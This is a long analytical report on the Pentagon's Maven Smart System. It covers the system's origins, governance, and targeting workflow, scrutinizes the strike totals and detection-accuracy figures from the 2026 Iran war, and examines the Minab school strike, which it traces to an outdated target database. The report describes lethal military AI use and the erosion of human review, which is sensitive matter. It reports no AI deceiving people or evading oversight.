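# The Maven Smart System as the Pentagon's "everything app"

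## What the Pentagon's AI chief said, and what the Maven Smart System is

The Maven Smart System (MSS) is the US military's main AI-enabled software platform for intelligence, targeting and command. It combines data from drones, satellites, radar and written intelligence on one map-based screen, where users can also plan and order operations, including strikes. Palantir, an American data-integration company, builds the platform and licenses it to the Pentagon. MSS grew out of Project Maven, a programme the Pentagon began in 2017 to bring AI to military users. All eleven US combatant commands, the headquarters that each direct operations in one region or function, now use MSS. Central Command, for example, covers the Middle East, and Transportation Command moves troops and supplies. The system drew wide attention in 2026, when it helped US forces strike thousands of targets in the early days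 of the war with Iran.

On 8 September 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and artificial intelligence officer, told the Billington CyberSecurity Summit in Washington that MSS had already replaced "six, eight, ten" IT systems that military personnel previously used to analyze data. The phrase "everything app" comes from the headline of Defense One's report on the talk, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. Stanley himself spoke of a "golden thread" of data that runs from the sensors, through the software that gathers and displays their output, to a decision and the resulting action. He also spoke of "horizontal integration". MSS began as a bridge between intelligence and operations staff, and the department is now working to add what other directorates hold: the readiness and location of forces, supply chains, budgets, and modeling and simulation. One reason is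 the Iran war, which showed that planners needed a 90-day picture of the munitions in stock.

The replacement of older systems is, in this account, something already done. The move into logistics and budgeting is partly still a plan.

### What the count covers

Stanley had given a similar number in March 2026, when he demonstrated MSS at Palantir's AI conference. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, quotes him as saying that one system now handled the path from finding a target to acting on it, which used to take "eight or nine systems" and people who moved detections between them by hand. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) reports that he also said decision-makers had to look at eight or nine systems every day, which MSS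 fused into "a single visualization tool".

These may all be the same systems, but Stanley was talking in March about the steps of a targeting process and the screens in front of a commander, and in September about data analysis in general. The range he gave in September sounds more like an estimate than a count. He did not name any of the systems either time, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a list of what it has retired because of MSS.

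The Pentagon does publish this kind of detail in smaller cases. In June 2026 the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2026), which Stanley heads, announced that a policy search application called GAMECHANGER would move from the War Data Platform to GenAI.mil on 26 June. Both platforms are separate from MSS. The War Data Platform is a Pentagon-wide programme that gives applications standardized access to the department's data. GenAI.mil is the Pentagon's main portal for commercial AI models, such as Google's Gemini, and is open to all personnel for general work. A similar notice for each of the six, eight or ten systems, giving the platform it leaves, the platform it joins and the date, would settle most of the uncertainty about Stanley's claim.

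The missing detail matters because "replaced" can mean two things. It can mean that the military switches an old system off, moves its data elsewhere, ends its contract, and has its users learn the new tool. It can also mean that the old system keeps running and MSS reads from it, so analysts no longer have to open it. Analysts save time either way, but in the second case the Pentagon keeps paying for both systems, and a wrong or outdated record in the old one will appear on the new map unless someone catches it.

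Much of the public evidence points to the second situation. A "visualization tool" is a layer over other systems. Central Command's version of MSS drew on 179 distinct data sources in 2024, according to a figure that CSIS takes from the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026), and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since risen significantly. When DefenseScoop asked Transportation Command about MSS in the spring of 2026, the command called it one of several tools it uses. However, CSIS describes analysts before MSS consulting disconnected systems and sometimes carrying printouts between terminals, and MSS seems to have ended much of that. It also has its own tools for managing targets and planning, so some older software for those jobs may have no users left. It is not publicly known whether anyone has shut that software down.

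Stanley is also not a neutral source. DefenseScoop, citing his LinkedIn profile, reported that he led Project Maven for part of his time in the Pentagon's intelligence directorate between late 2021 and early 2024. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that Stanley's March demonstration was an "extended Palantir commercial". The count may still be right, but outsiders have few ways to check it because Project Maven's budget is classified and the programme has for years been exempt from reporters' requests under the Freedom of Information Act.

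### MSS and Project Maven

People often use "Maven" to mean both the programme and the platform. Project Maven is the wider programme, and it includes work that has no user interface of its own, above all the development of computer-vision models, which use AI to find and label objects in images and video. MSS is the software in which users see the results. For example, when a model detects a vehicle in drone footage, the vehicle appears in MSS inside a yellow box, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label. Many of the other feeds in MSS do not involve Project Maven's models. If something goes wrong, the fault may therefore lie in a model, a data source, the platform, or how the user used them.

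Palantir's unpublished documentation, which CSIS reviewed, lists six baseline capabilities for MSS. Four are unsurprising for a targeting system: managing the picture of the battlespace, managing targets, planning and executing operations with AI, and displaying computer-vision detections. The fifth, "machine-assisted disclosure", helps staff decide which intelligence they may share with allies. The sixth is generative AI, based on large language models (LLMs), which are trained on very large amounts of text and can answer questions and draft or analyze documents.

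Palantir does not present the list as complete, but logistics, readiness and budgeting are not on it. Before a redesign in November 2026, the CDAO's website described MSS more narrowly still, as a tactical platform that analyzes and fuses sensor data to detect objects in real time. It described the War Data Platform as the system for integrating data across the department. The uses that Stanley named in September go well beyond the official description of MSS and are close to the role of the War Data Platform, which his own office runs.

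### From drone video to a command platform

Project Maven began as a response to US drones in Iraq and Afghanistan recording far more video than analysts could watch, some of which nobody reviewed. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel working at the Pentagon, proposed that AI review the footage first. To show that it could, a colleague paid a San Francisco startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular kind of object appeared. Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work was impressed and approved the project in April 2017. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, retells this early history (Kraus, 2026).

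Work wanted AI in the field by the end of that year, and the team met that deadline with algorithms that identified objects in footage from drones over Somalia. The special operators there found the software useless and disconnected it.

Stanley explained this sort of failure in the March talk, which the online publication Pirate Wires also covered. The team had first hypothesized that AI would work once the "warfighter" had it. The models could pick out cars and people, but the work around them still ran on whiteboards, PowerPoint slides, paper, chat and email, and there was nowhere to send a detection. The team concluded that the problem was workflow, meaning how the military made decisions. Stanley returned to this idea in September, when he said that the organizations that had done best with AI were those that changed how they operated rather than automating what they already did.

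This account is plausible, and it explains why MSS puts the steps of a decision on the same screen as the data. It also somewhat understates the models' flaws. With help from a contractor, the operators in Somalia later found the detections useful at times, and during one live raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. Yet as Kraus notes, Maven's detections at that stage were wrong more than half the time. A better workflow would not have been enough to fix a tool with that error rate, so better models must also account for some of the later success.

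In 2018 Google's employees discovered that the company was supplying AI to the project. They protested, and Google decided not to renew its contract. CSIS dates Google's withdrawal to that year, but the company's algorithms supported Maven's work in Afghanistan until the contract ran out in 2019. Another firm then maintained them until early 2020, when Apple bought that firm and ended that work.

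Google and Palantir did different jobs for Maven, although Palantir is sometimes described as Google's replacement. Google supplied algorithms, and early users mostly viewed the detections in whatever software they already had for watching drone footage. In 2018 Cukor began working on a platform made for Maven with several organizations, including Palantir and the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University. He knew Palantir's software from Afghanistan, where he had helped introduce it in 2011. Palantir's prototype gradually won out and became MSS. The contract also mattered to Palantir because its business with the Pentagon had seemed to be winding down.

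The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing MSS for targeting in 2020. The system's first large use was in Ukraine. From the spring of 2022, the corps used Maven to pass "points of interest" to Ukrainian forces, a euphemism for "targets" meant to avoid suggesting that the United States had entered the war. It sent 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest day. The system then spread quickly. When the Pentagon signed its first contract with Palantir for MSS in May 2024, Palantir executives expected the work to cover five combatant commands at first. NATO acquired its own version in the spring of 2025.

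MSS reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimates that it later had roughly 80,000, but it extrapolated that figure from an older total using Palantir's claim that the number of users doubles every six months.

### Who runs it

Responsibility for Maven has moved several times. The programme began in the office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence and Security. In 2022 the Biden administration split most of it between the CDAO and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite and aerial imagery for the government. The NGA took the computer-vision models and other imagery work, while the CDAO paid for the MSS licences and managed the text functions. In a March 2026 memo, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered that oversight of the whole platform move to the CDAO within 30 days and that MSS become a permanent budgeted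 programme.

Feinberg justified the change by pointing to Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), the Pentagon's aim of linking sensors, weapons and commanders across all the services and allied forces. The CDAO describes CJADC2 as a series of connected capabilities. Because it isn't a single product, its progress is hard to judge. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found in April 2025 that the Pentagon had no framework to guide CJADC2 and had neither set concrete goals nor tracked progress towards them. MSS is now a core part of the effort, but it is hard to say how much of CJADC2 it provides if nobody has defined what the finished whole should do.

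The CDAO is a fairly new office. Defense Daily's *Pentagon’s New Lead Data And AI Office Reaches Full Operational Capability* reported that it absorbed three earlier bodies: the chief data officer, the Defense Digital Service and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. At first it answered directly to the deputy secretary of defense. In August 2025 the deputy secretary placed it under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The CDAO (2025) presented the change as a way to speed up the department's adoption of AI, while some analysts feared that it would sideline the office. Andrew Mapes, then the office's acting second-in-command, argued in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move let it work much more quickly.

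On 13 November 2026 the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office (SIO). The Department of War, as the administration calls the Department of Defense, announced the change in an official release, which Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) summarized. In the release, the department lists MSS among the programmes that the office supports and promises that existing programmes will continue without interruption. The new name follows from an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September. The order requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The name does not mean that the office has systems that exceed human abilities, which is what researchers usually mean by superintelligence.

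The renaming had one practical effect. The office redesigned its website and removed every name except Stanley's and Mapes's. Citing an anonymous source, Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that Army Colonel Molly Solsbury was no longer the director of the MSS programme. The source also suggested that several other senior posts were empty. Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm Solsbury's role or say who was running the programme.

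## Targeting: from many screens to one

Targeting is the oldest use of MSS and the one with the most public evidence. The military uses the word for the whole process of finding something to attack, identifying it, determining whether an attack is legal, choosing a weapon, getting approval and checking the result. Before MSS, US forces used separate systems for these steps, and staff moved information between them by hand.

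### The work before MSS

A targeting decision may draw on drone video, ground radar, intercepted signals, written reports and synthetic aperture radar, which can make images through cloud and at night. Many of these systems used their manufacturers' own data formats, and CSIS notes that they did not communicate easily with one another. An analyst who wanted to know whether a truck in a video was also the source of a radio signal might have to open two systems and compare the coordinates. Analysts also had far more material than they could look through. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review the images its satellites took in a single day.

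Drew Cukor, Project Maven's first chief, said in a March 2026 interview that analysts had spent 3 percent of their time on analysis and the other 97 percent "just to get the damn data together". These figures are his recollection, and he championed the alternative to this way of working. Nobody seems to have timed the work, but his own experience is consistent with his account. In Afghanistan, a few months after the attacks of September 2001, he kept the names of al-Qaeda targets in Excel tables and drew their connections in PowerPoint. Kraus reports that when US forces there began using an earlier Palantir product a decade later, it showed that they had raided one location at least 20 times.

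*Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examines how the military developed MSS. It reports that without MSS, the staff in Army artillery units who coordinate artillery, missiles and air-dropped weapons had no easy access to satellite images. They also requested permission and matched munitions to targets manually, which left many chances for error.

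Much of what MSS changed has little to do with AI. Putting the data on one map, with a location and time attached to each item, would save analysts time even if a person still looked at every image. Cukor's 97 percent figure refers to this work of gathering data. The AI models address a separate problem, the images that nobody has time to look at.

### One target, step by step

If a drone films a missile launcher, the video reaches MSS as one of many feeds (Central Command's version had 179 in 2024) and appears on the map with anything other sensors have recorded nearby. What each user sees depends on their role and security clearance.

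A computer-vision model then searches each frame of the video for objects. Developers have trained it on images in which people had labeled the objects, and a single algorithm might need 10,000 of these images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven. In Maven's early years, a model would recognize a vehicle in one frame and miss it in the next, which made the labels flicker and distracted operators. Manson describes this in Hendrix's *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026), an interview about the book. The developers also had to decide whether to mark a person with a box or a solid blob, since a blob could hide a weapon on the person's shoulder.

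At this stage the software has only proposed that the object is a launcher. An analyst then accepts or rejects the label. How much judgment the analyst exercises depends on the time and attention they give it. One officer told Manson about agreeing with the algorithm in a quick rhythm: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

Even after the launcher is correctly labeled, staff must establish that it is a lawful target and how urgent it is compared with others. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that MSS can suggest targets and help users rank priorities. Large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, can summarize the relevant documents, but they do not find the launcher in the video.

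The next step is to choose a weapon. A recommendation algorithm ranks the aircraft or other forces that could carry out the strike, and the user picks one after comparing how soon each could strike, how far away it is and how much fuel it would need. CSIS writes that the same interface shows where civilians are, but does not say whether their presence affects the ranking.

The request then goes up the chain of command inside MSS. A commander approves it, and the user sends the order without leaving the platform. Afterwards sensors observe the site, analysts judge the damage, and MSS can store their assessment alongside the earlier records.

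The developers of MSS told Manson in 2023 and 2024 that people had been present at six points in the decision process. With MSS, computers were replacing them at three of those points, and at a fourth the person was becoming a supervisor. That left two, including the final decision to strike. Military leaders often promise to always keep a "human in the loop", but Manson points out that the Pentagon's written policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Supervision might satisfy that wording. General Chris Donahue, who led the 18th Airborne Corps when it used Maven to help Ukraine, went further and told her that "all this stuff will become automated".

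The launcher in this example is a dynamic target, one that forces find or decide to attack during an operation. For deliberate targets, such as headquarters buildings, Central Command keeps a list that the United States has built up over decades from intelligence and satellite images. Military lawyers examine the list, and human reviewers look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Former officials told Albergotti that reviewers would normally send a target to computer vision only if they noticed an anomaly. The compound in Minab where a US missile hit a school was probably on this list. MSS can still speed up planning for strikes on such targets, even if no AI model found or checked them.

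### Twenty people against two thousand

The best-known evidence that MSS makes targeting more efficient comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises run by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Probasco reports that, using MSS, about 20 people in the corps matched the performance of the more than 2,000 who staffed the US targeting cell for urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many regard that cell as the most efficient in US military history.

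Scarlet Dragon was used to develop the software as much as to test it. In each 90-day cycle, the corps and the developers set goals, changed the software, tried it in an exercise and collected complaints. Participants practised the full process, from finding possible targets to firing. They began with simple simulations and ended with real units firing live rounds at practice targets. The Navy, Air Force and Space Force also took part at various times, and NATO members joined an exercise in 2023.

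It is much less clear what the corps matched. Probasco gives no measure, such as targets per day, minutes per target or the share of correct decisions, and she doesn't cite a source for the comparison or say who made it. Her study was about how the military and its contractors managed to build MSS, not how well it performed, and she considered details of the system's use unsuitable for publication. Her team interviewed participants between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise. The corps, which had an interest in the result, supplied data from MSS under a formal agreement. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which had worked on the early Maven platform, was a partner in the research. The comparison may still be true, but it isn't an independent test.

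The 2003 figure of 2,000 people also needs care, because it may count the staff of an entire headquarters. The U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), a statistical summary of the air war, lists 1,966 people at the whole air operations centre in Saudi Arabia on 21 March 2003. If the comparison uses that total, it sets 20 people who did one job against a centre that also planned missions for some 1,800 aircraft and managed refueling and airspace. The cell that handled urgent targets would have been only part of that centre.

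The same summary gives an idea of that cell's output. Over 30 days, coalition aircraft flew 156 missions against "time-sensitive" targets, a category limited to leaders, terrorists and weapons of mass destruction, and 686 against other dynamic targets, or about 28 a day in total. A team of 20 with modern software could plausibly manage this number. That would still be a real saving in staff, but a smaller achievement than the one-to-a-hundred ratio suggests.

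In an exercise, a wrong choice of target does no harm, and the organizers can easily discover it because they know what the practice targets are. A real enemy hides, uses decoys and jams communications, and nearby civilians may have vehicles that look like military ones. Company engineers also worked beside the soldiers during Scarlet Dragon, taught them the system and took their feedback. Probasco's team confirmed that at least 21 companies had helped to build MSS, and some interviewees put the number as high as 70. The count of 20 people in the cell presumably excludes those companies' staff, so some of the work that 2,000 people did in 2003 may have moved to contractors, who label data, retrain models and keep the platform running.

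The study's more persuasive evidence is about how soldiers treated the algorithms. When the weather changed, they noticed that one algorithm had become less accurate and worked with the developers to improve it. Operators sometimes switched algorithms off for the same reason. These users were experienced and had the developers close at hand. The National Guard members and others who have since joined MSS may not notice a failing model as quickly.

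Army leaders hope to go much further and make 1,000 good decisions in an hour, counting both the targets they choose and those they dismiss. If a cell of 20 people divided the work evenly, with one person per decision, each decision could take 72 seconds. That is enough time to confirm what an image shows, but probably not to also investigate who is inside a building.

### The strike totals in Iran

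Operation Epic Fury, the US air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, was the first war in which the United States used MSS on this scale. Two days after it began, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said US forces had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours (New Kerala, *US Reveals Epic Fury*). CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) put the total at more than 13,000 by 6 April. Stanley later credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days and called this "data-centric warfare" (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

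The average is about 340 targets a day, but the pace varied considerably. The totals come from Mobility Engineering's *Central Command Claims Strikes on 5,000 Targets in Operation Epic Fury*, which covers the first ten days, and two Central Command documents, *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) and *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026). The daily rates below are approximate because they are calculated from these rounded totals.

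| Point in the campaign | Total targets struck | Average per day since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Day 10 | More than 5,000 | 440 |
| Day 13 | About 6,000 | 330 |
| Day 29 | More than 11,000 | 310 |
| Day 38 | More than 13,000 | 220 |

The rate fell by more than half after the first day and was lowest at the end. This looks like a military working through a list it had prepared in advance. If MSS had mainly been finding new targets, one might expect the rate to fall less as users gained practice. Tired crews, shrinking stocks of munitions or a shortage of targets worth hitting could also produce a similar pattern.

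CSIS calls the first day's total "a tenfold increase over what was possible in the pre-MSS era" but gives no source. That would mean the US military could strike only about 100 targets a day before MSS, which is hard to believe given the 2003 air campaign in Iraq. Air Force Magazine (2003) put the total for that campaign at 19,898 aim points, or more than 660 a day over 30 days. One target can have several aim points, since a large building may need bombs in different places. But an average of 100 targets a day would require between six and seven aim points per target. That is very unlikely, because 78 percent of the aim points came from attacks on ground forces, where an aim point would often have been a single vehicle or gun.

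*How Project Maven taught the military to love AI*, in The Verge, puts the first day of strikes on Iran at nearly double the scale of the "shock and awe" attack that opened the 2003 Iraq war. The article attributes the acceleration to AI, but an increase of this size could also come from more aircraft, better weapons or a longer target list.

The figure of ten may have come from a different claim. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster, and that LLMs added a fivefold gain. A tenfold gain is possible for analysts. Cukor estimated that a job that once took 100 hours involved 97 hours of gathering data and three of analysis. If MSS cut the gathering to seven hours, the job would take ten. But faster analysis would not increase the number of bombers the Air Force has.

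MSS could process around 1,000 targets a day before it had LLMs and 5,000 with them, Manson told GZERO Media (2026). US forces in Iran never came near 5,000 strikes in a day, and after the first day they averaged well under 1,000. For most of the campaign, then, the limit was probably aircraft, munitions, human review or the number of worthwhile targets, rather than the capacity to process targets.

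Central Command described the forces as the "largest regional concentration of American military firepower in a generation". By 28 March they had flown more than 11,000 combat flights and struck more than 11,000 targets, or roughly one target per flight. The ratio isn't exact, because some of the strikes came from missiles and one-way attack drones, but it shows how closely the total depended on the number of aircraft in the air.

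Prepared lists also explain a large part of the total. According to LatestLY, an Indian news site, Caine said on 8 April that more than 4,000 of the 13,000 targets were dynamic, meaning they emerged in real time. The other two thirds or so were presumably on lists before the aircraft took off. MSS may have helped planners assign weapons to these targets and track them, which could matter a great deal on a day with 1,000 strikes. But staff had built the lists over many years, largely without MSS.

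Dynamic targets are where MSS should make the most difference, because there is little time to collect data and choose a weapon. The 4,000 dynamic targets in Iran come to about 100 a day, three to four times the rate of urgent and dynamic missions in Iraq in 2003. This is perhaps the fairest comparison available, and it suggests a substantial gain, but it depends heavily on what counts as dynamic. The gain would disappear if the 2003 count included attacks in which pilots searched an assigned area for enemy forces or supported troops on the ground. Pilots must have found many of those targets in real time as well.

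Central Command does not appear to have published how many people worked on targeting for Epic Fury. In 2003, US forces hit a comparable or larger number of points with nearly 2,000 staff in the air operations centre. If Central Command managed Epic Fury with a few hundred, MSS may have greatly reduced the staff needed, even without raising the number of strikes. There is also no public count of the targets that MSS found first, and no public figure for the time from detection to strike with and without it.

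Central Command's commander has said that AI cut some processes from days and hours to seconds. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson repeats his statement and describes Americans in the Ukraine war finding targets that Ukrainians sometimes acted on within seconds. These accounts make it likely that MSS speeds up parts of the work considerably, but they don't show how much faster the whole process became. If approval takes an hour, for example, the process still takes more than an hour after a document search is cut from ten minutes to ten seconds.

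Manson cautions that the strike total "doesn't have to be because of AI". "Struck" also does not mean that a strike destroyed its target or that the target was the right one.

### How often the detections are right

There is less evidence on Maven's accuracy than on its speed, and most of it is old. The earliest figures come from December 2017, when Maven's algorithms analyzed video from a small ScanEagle drone in the Middle East. According to a report from that month reposted by UAS Vision, the algorithms identified people, cars and types of building with about 60 percent accuracy after a few days. Software updates raised that to around 80 percent in just over a week. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats the 80 percent figure and attributes it to Defense One. In Somalia, where Maven arrived the same month, most early detections were wrong.

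Differences in terrain may explain part of the gap. *Point, click, destroy* reports that models that succeeded 70 percent of the time in Afghanistan fell to 30 percent in the Philippines, because people there walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine, the algorithms performed poorly in snow and on tanks that had lost their turrets, so the developers gathered new satellite images and retrained the models overnight. A model's accuracy in one war therefore doesn't reliably predict its accuracy at the start of the next.

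In the most useful published comparison, from 2024, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time and Maven about 60 percent, according to a Nordot report citing Bloomberg. Maven was much faster than the soldiers, but its accuracy fell to 30 percent in snow.

Newer rates are hard to find. CSIS writes that MSS has improved dramatically "by all accounts" since the Scarlet Dragon assessment, which is plausible given the progress of computer vision since 2024. But CSIS gives no error rate, and the models used in Iran may have performed much better than the 2024 figures suggest or been poorly suited to Iranian terrain. The Pentagon could publish a rate for common objects without revealing which images a model had examined, though an adversary might learn something about the system's weaknesses from it.

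A single percentage also doesn't distinguish between two kinds of error. A model can draw a box around a tractor and label it a tank, or it can miss a real tank. Human validation is a good defence against false alarms, because the analyst sees the box and can reject it. It does little to catch missed tanks, because there is no box to check and the analyst may have stopped watching the raw video. The 2024 comparison gives the share of tanks that Maven identified but not the number of false alarms, while the Somalia figure is mostly about false alarms, so the two can't be used to show a trend.

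Speed can also weaken the check on false alarms. Manson told GZERO Media that the process before a commander's decision now moves so fast that people are losing the ability to verify what they see. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and Project Maven's founding director, warned Albergotti of a future risk of "short-circuiting critical human review". Neither offers data on how often reviewers in Iran approved a wrong label.

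Even a correct detection can lead to a mistaken strike. In October 2019, during the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, a Maven model detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) identifies the men inside as farm workers on their way home from an olive press. Two died, and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

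The model correctly detected a vehicle, but its output did not show who was inside or why the vehicle was near the raid, and the commander had very little time to find out. That danger would remain even if a model never mislabeled an object. The episode predates the 18th Airborne Corps' testing of MSS for targeting, so it is evidence about Maven's computer vision and the decisions people make with it.

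In *Maven's dawn* (2026), a version of the article for the civilian-harm monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm in Somalia. US strikes and civilian deaths both rose after Maven arrived, but this doesn't establish that the AI caused the deaths. Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, notes that changes in US policy also contributed to the rise. The number of strikes that used Maven's algorithms remains classified, so outsiders cannot compare those strikes with the rest.

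Supporters of Maven argue that better detection saves civilians. A US drone strike killed ten Afghan civilians during the withdrawal from Kabul, and one team member said they would have lived if the military had adopted Maven's AI for drone video sooner. Maven had no part in that strike. A model might have spotted something the drone's operators overlooked, but this is a guess about a single case. To test whether better detection saves civilians, researchers would need records of strikes that commanders called off because of a Maven detection, and the Pentagon does not appear to have released any.

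## The Minab school strike

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of Operation Epic Fury, US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. More than 150 people died, most of them children. US target records still listed the building as part of a naval base, years after Iran had turned it into a school. The entry was in an old database that MSS had not replaced, and accounts differ on whether MSS made the mistake more likely.

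### The site and the strike

The school is on the same block as buildings of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps Navy, which were a lawful target, and its own building was once part of that base. The New York Times (2026) compared satellite images and found that a fence separating the school from the base went up between 2013 and 2016. Watchtowers near the building were removed, three public entrances opened, a sports field appeared on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. In *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, Erfan (2026) writes that this work ended in 2017 and that a 2018 satellite image showed playground markings.

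Officials told the Times that the building had not always been a school, and it is unclear when the school opened. But Just Security's legal analysis of the strike, *When Intelligence Fails*, notes that the school had been online for years. Albergotti reports that Reuters found it in a scan of Iranian business listings.

The missiles hit between about 10:00 and 10:45 a.m., when 170 to 264 pupils were at the school. Just Security describes three hits. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room and called their parents to collect them. The second missile hit that room, and the third probably landed close by. A UN fact-finding mission counted two missiles, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* describes satellite images showing at least six hits inside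 the naval compound and another on the school.

The number and timing of the missile hits matter because forces must call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military (Human Rights Watch, 2026). Nobody outside the inquiry knows whether anyone checked the result of the first hit before the next missile arrived.

President Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike, but the United States is the only country in the war known to use Tomahawks. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, acknowledged on 19 May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026).

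The death tolls differ by source. The table also draws on Yeung's *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime* (2026) and CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, published in March.

| Dead | Children among them | Who gave the figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 156 | 120 | Minab's prosecutor | Shalev; Yeung |
| 157 | 123 | UN fact-finding mission | EconoTimes |
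| At least 175 | Most of them | Iranian officials, in March | The New York Times |
| At least 182 | 168 | Iranian state media | CNN |

The highest figure may be a misunderstanding, since AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* treats state media's 168 as the total number of dead, not the number of children. The prosecutor's count is the most detailed, listing 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician, although these add up to 155. The UN mission's figure is within one death of his total, so about 156 is probably the best estimate. But the mission did not get the access to Iran it asked for, and AP notes there has been no final accounting.

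### How the school stayed on the target list

The Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB) is the official US record of potential military targets. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets for the military, oversees it. Each target has a "basic encyclopedia" number, and according to Newswav, military agencies and commands are responsible for keeping the intelligence under that number up to date.

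MIDB dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times report, says that at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. If an analyst records a change in one of those, somebody must also enter it in MIDB, or the old classification will remain for everyone who looks up the site. Outdated records had already caused trouble in Syria in the mid-2010s, when some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

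The DIA's planned replacement, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), is supposed to automate much of this work but is years behind schedule. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office had already pointed to long-standing deficiencies.

In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes at the Minab site and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the information never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times over the years, but nobody corrected its database entry.

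The Decoder, citing The New York Times, adds that the imagery used was seven years old. Imagery from about 2019 should have shown the fence and the playground, since both were visible in the 2018 image that Bloomberg described. If these dates are right, the imagery's age, which is often given as a cause of the mistake, would not seem to explain why the school was missed. Perhaps nobody looked closely, or reviewers interpreted the image based on the label they already had.

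The DIA then passed the site to Central Command with "target coding" that marked the school building as military. Officers there were responsible for checking this data and used it to create the strike coordinates. When the DIA's data is old, intelligence officers are expected to update it with imagery or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. As of March, investigators did not know how the outdated data had reached Central Command or whether the DIA had anything newer.

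An optional procedure called target vetting, which tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, might have caught the error. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it used this procedure.

Staff who specialize in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site either. According to Erfan's summary of the Bloomberg report, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered cuts that reduced such staff by roughly 90 percent, to fewer than 20 across the department. Central Command's team went from ten people to one. EconoTimes, which draws on the same report, also links the missing assessment to staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role. Neither source shows that a larger team would have identified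 the school among more than 1,000 targets, but finding schools is much more that team's job than anyone else's.

Some of the neglect went back further. The New York Times reported that Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the DIA, which concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea. Shanahan, Project Maven's first director, said targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs.

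### What officials and reporters have said about AI

The New York Times published the first detailed account on 11 March, citing people briefed on the military's preliminary findings. Investigators had examined whether AI models or other data-processing software were to blame. Officials thought this unlikely and attributed the strike to a common human error in wartime. The same day, The Washington Post (2026) reported that the probable cause was an intelligence error on the target list.

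The Times also wrote that Claude worked with MSS to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Both accounts could describe the same work if Claude was sorting or summarizing entries from lists that people had already built. Neither account shows that Claude handled the entry for Minab.

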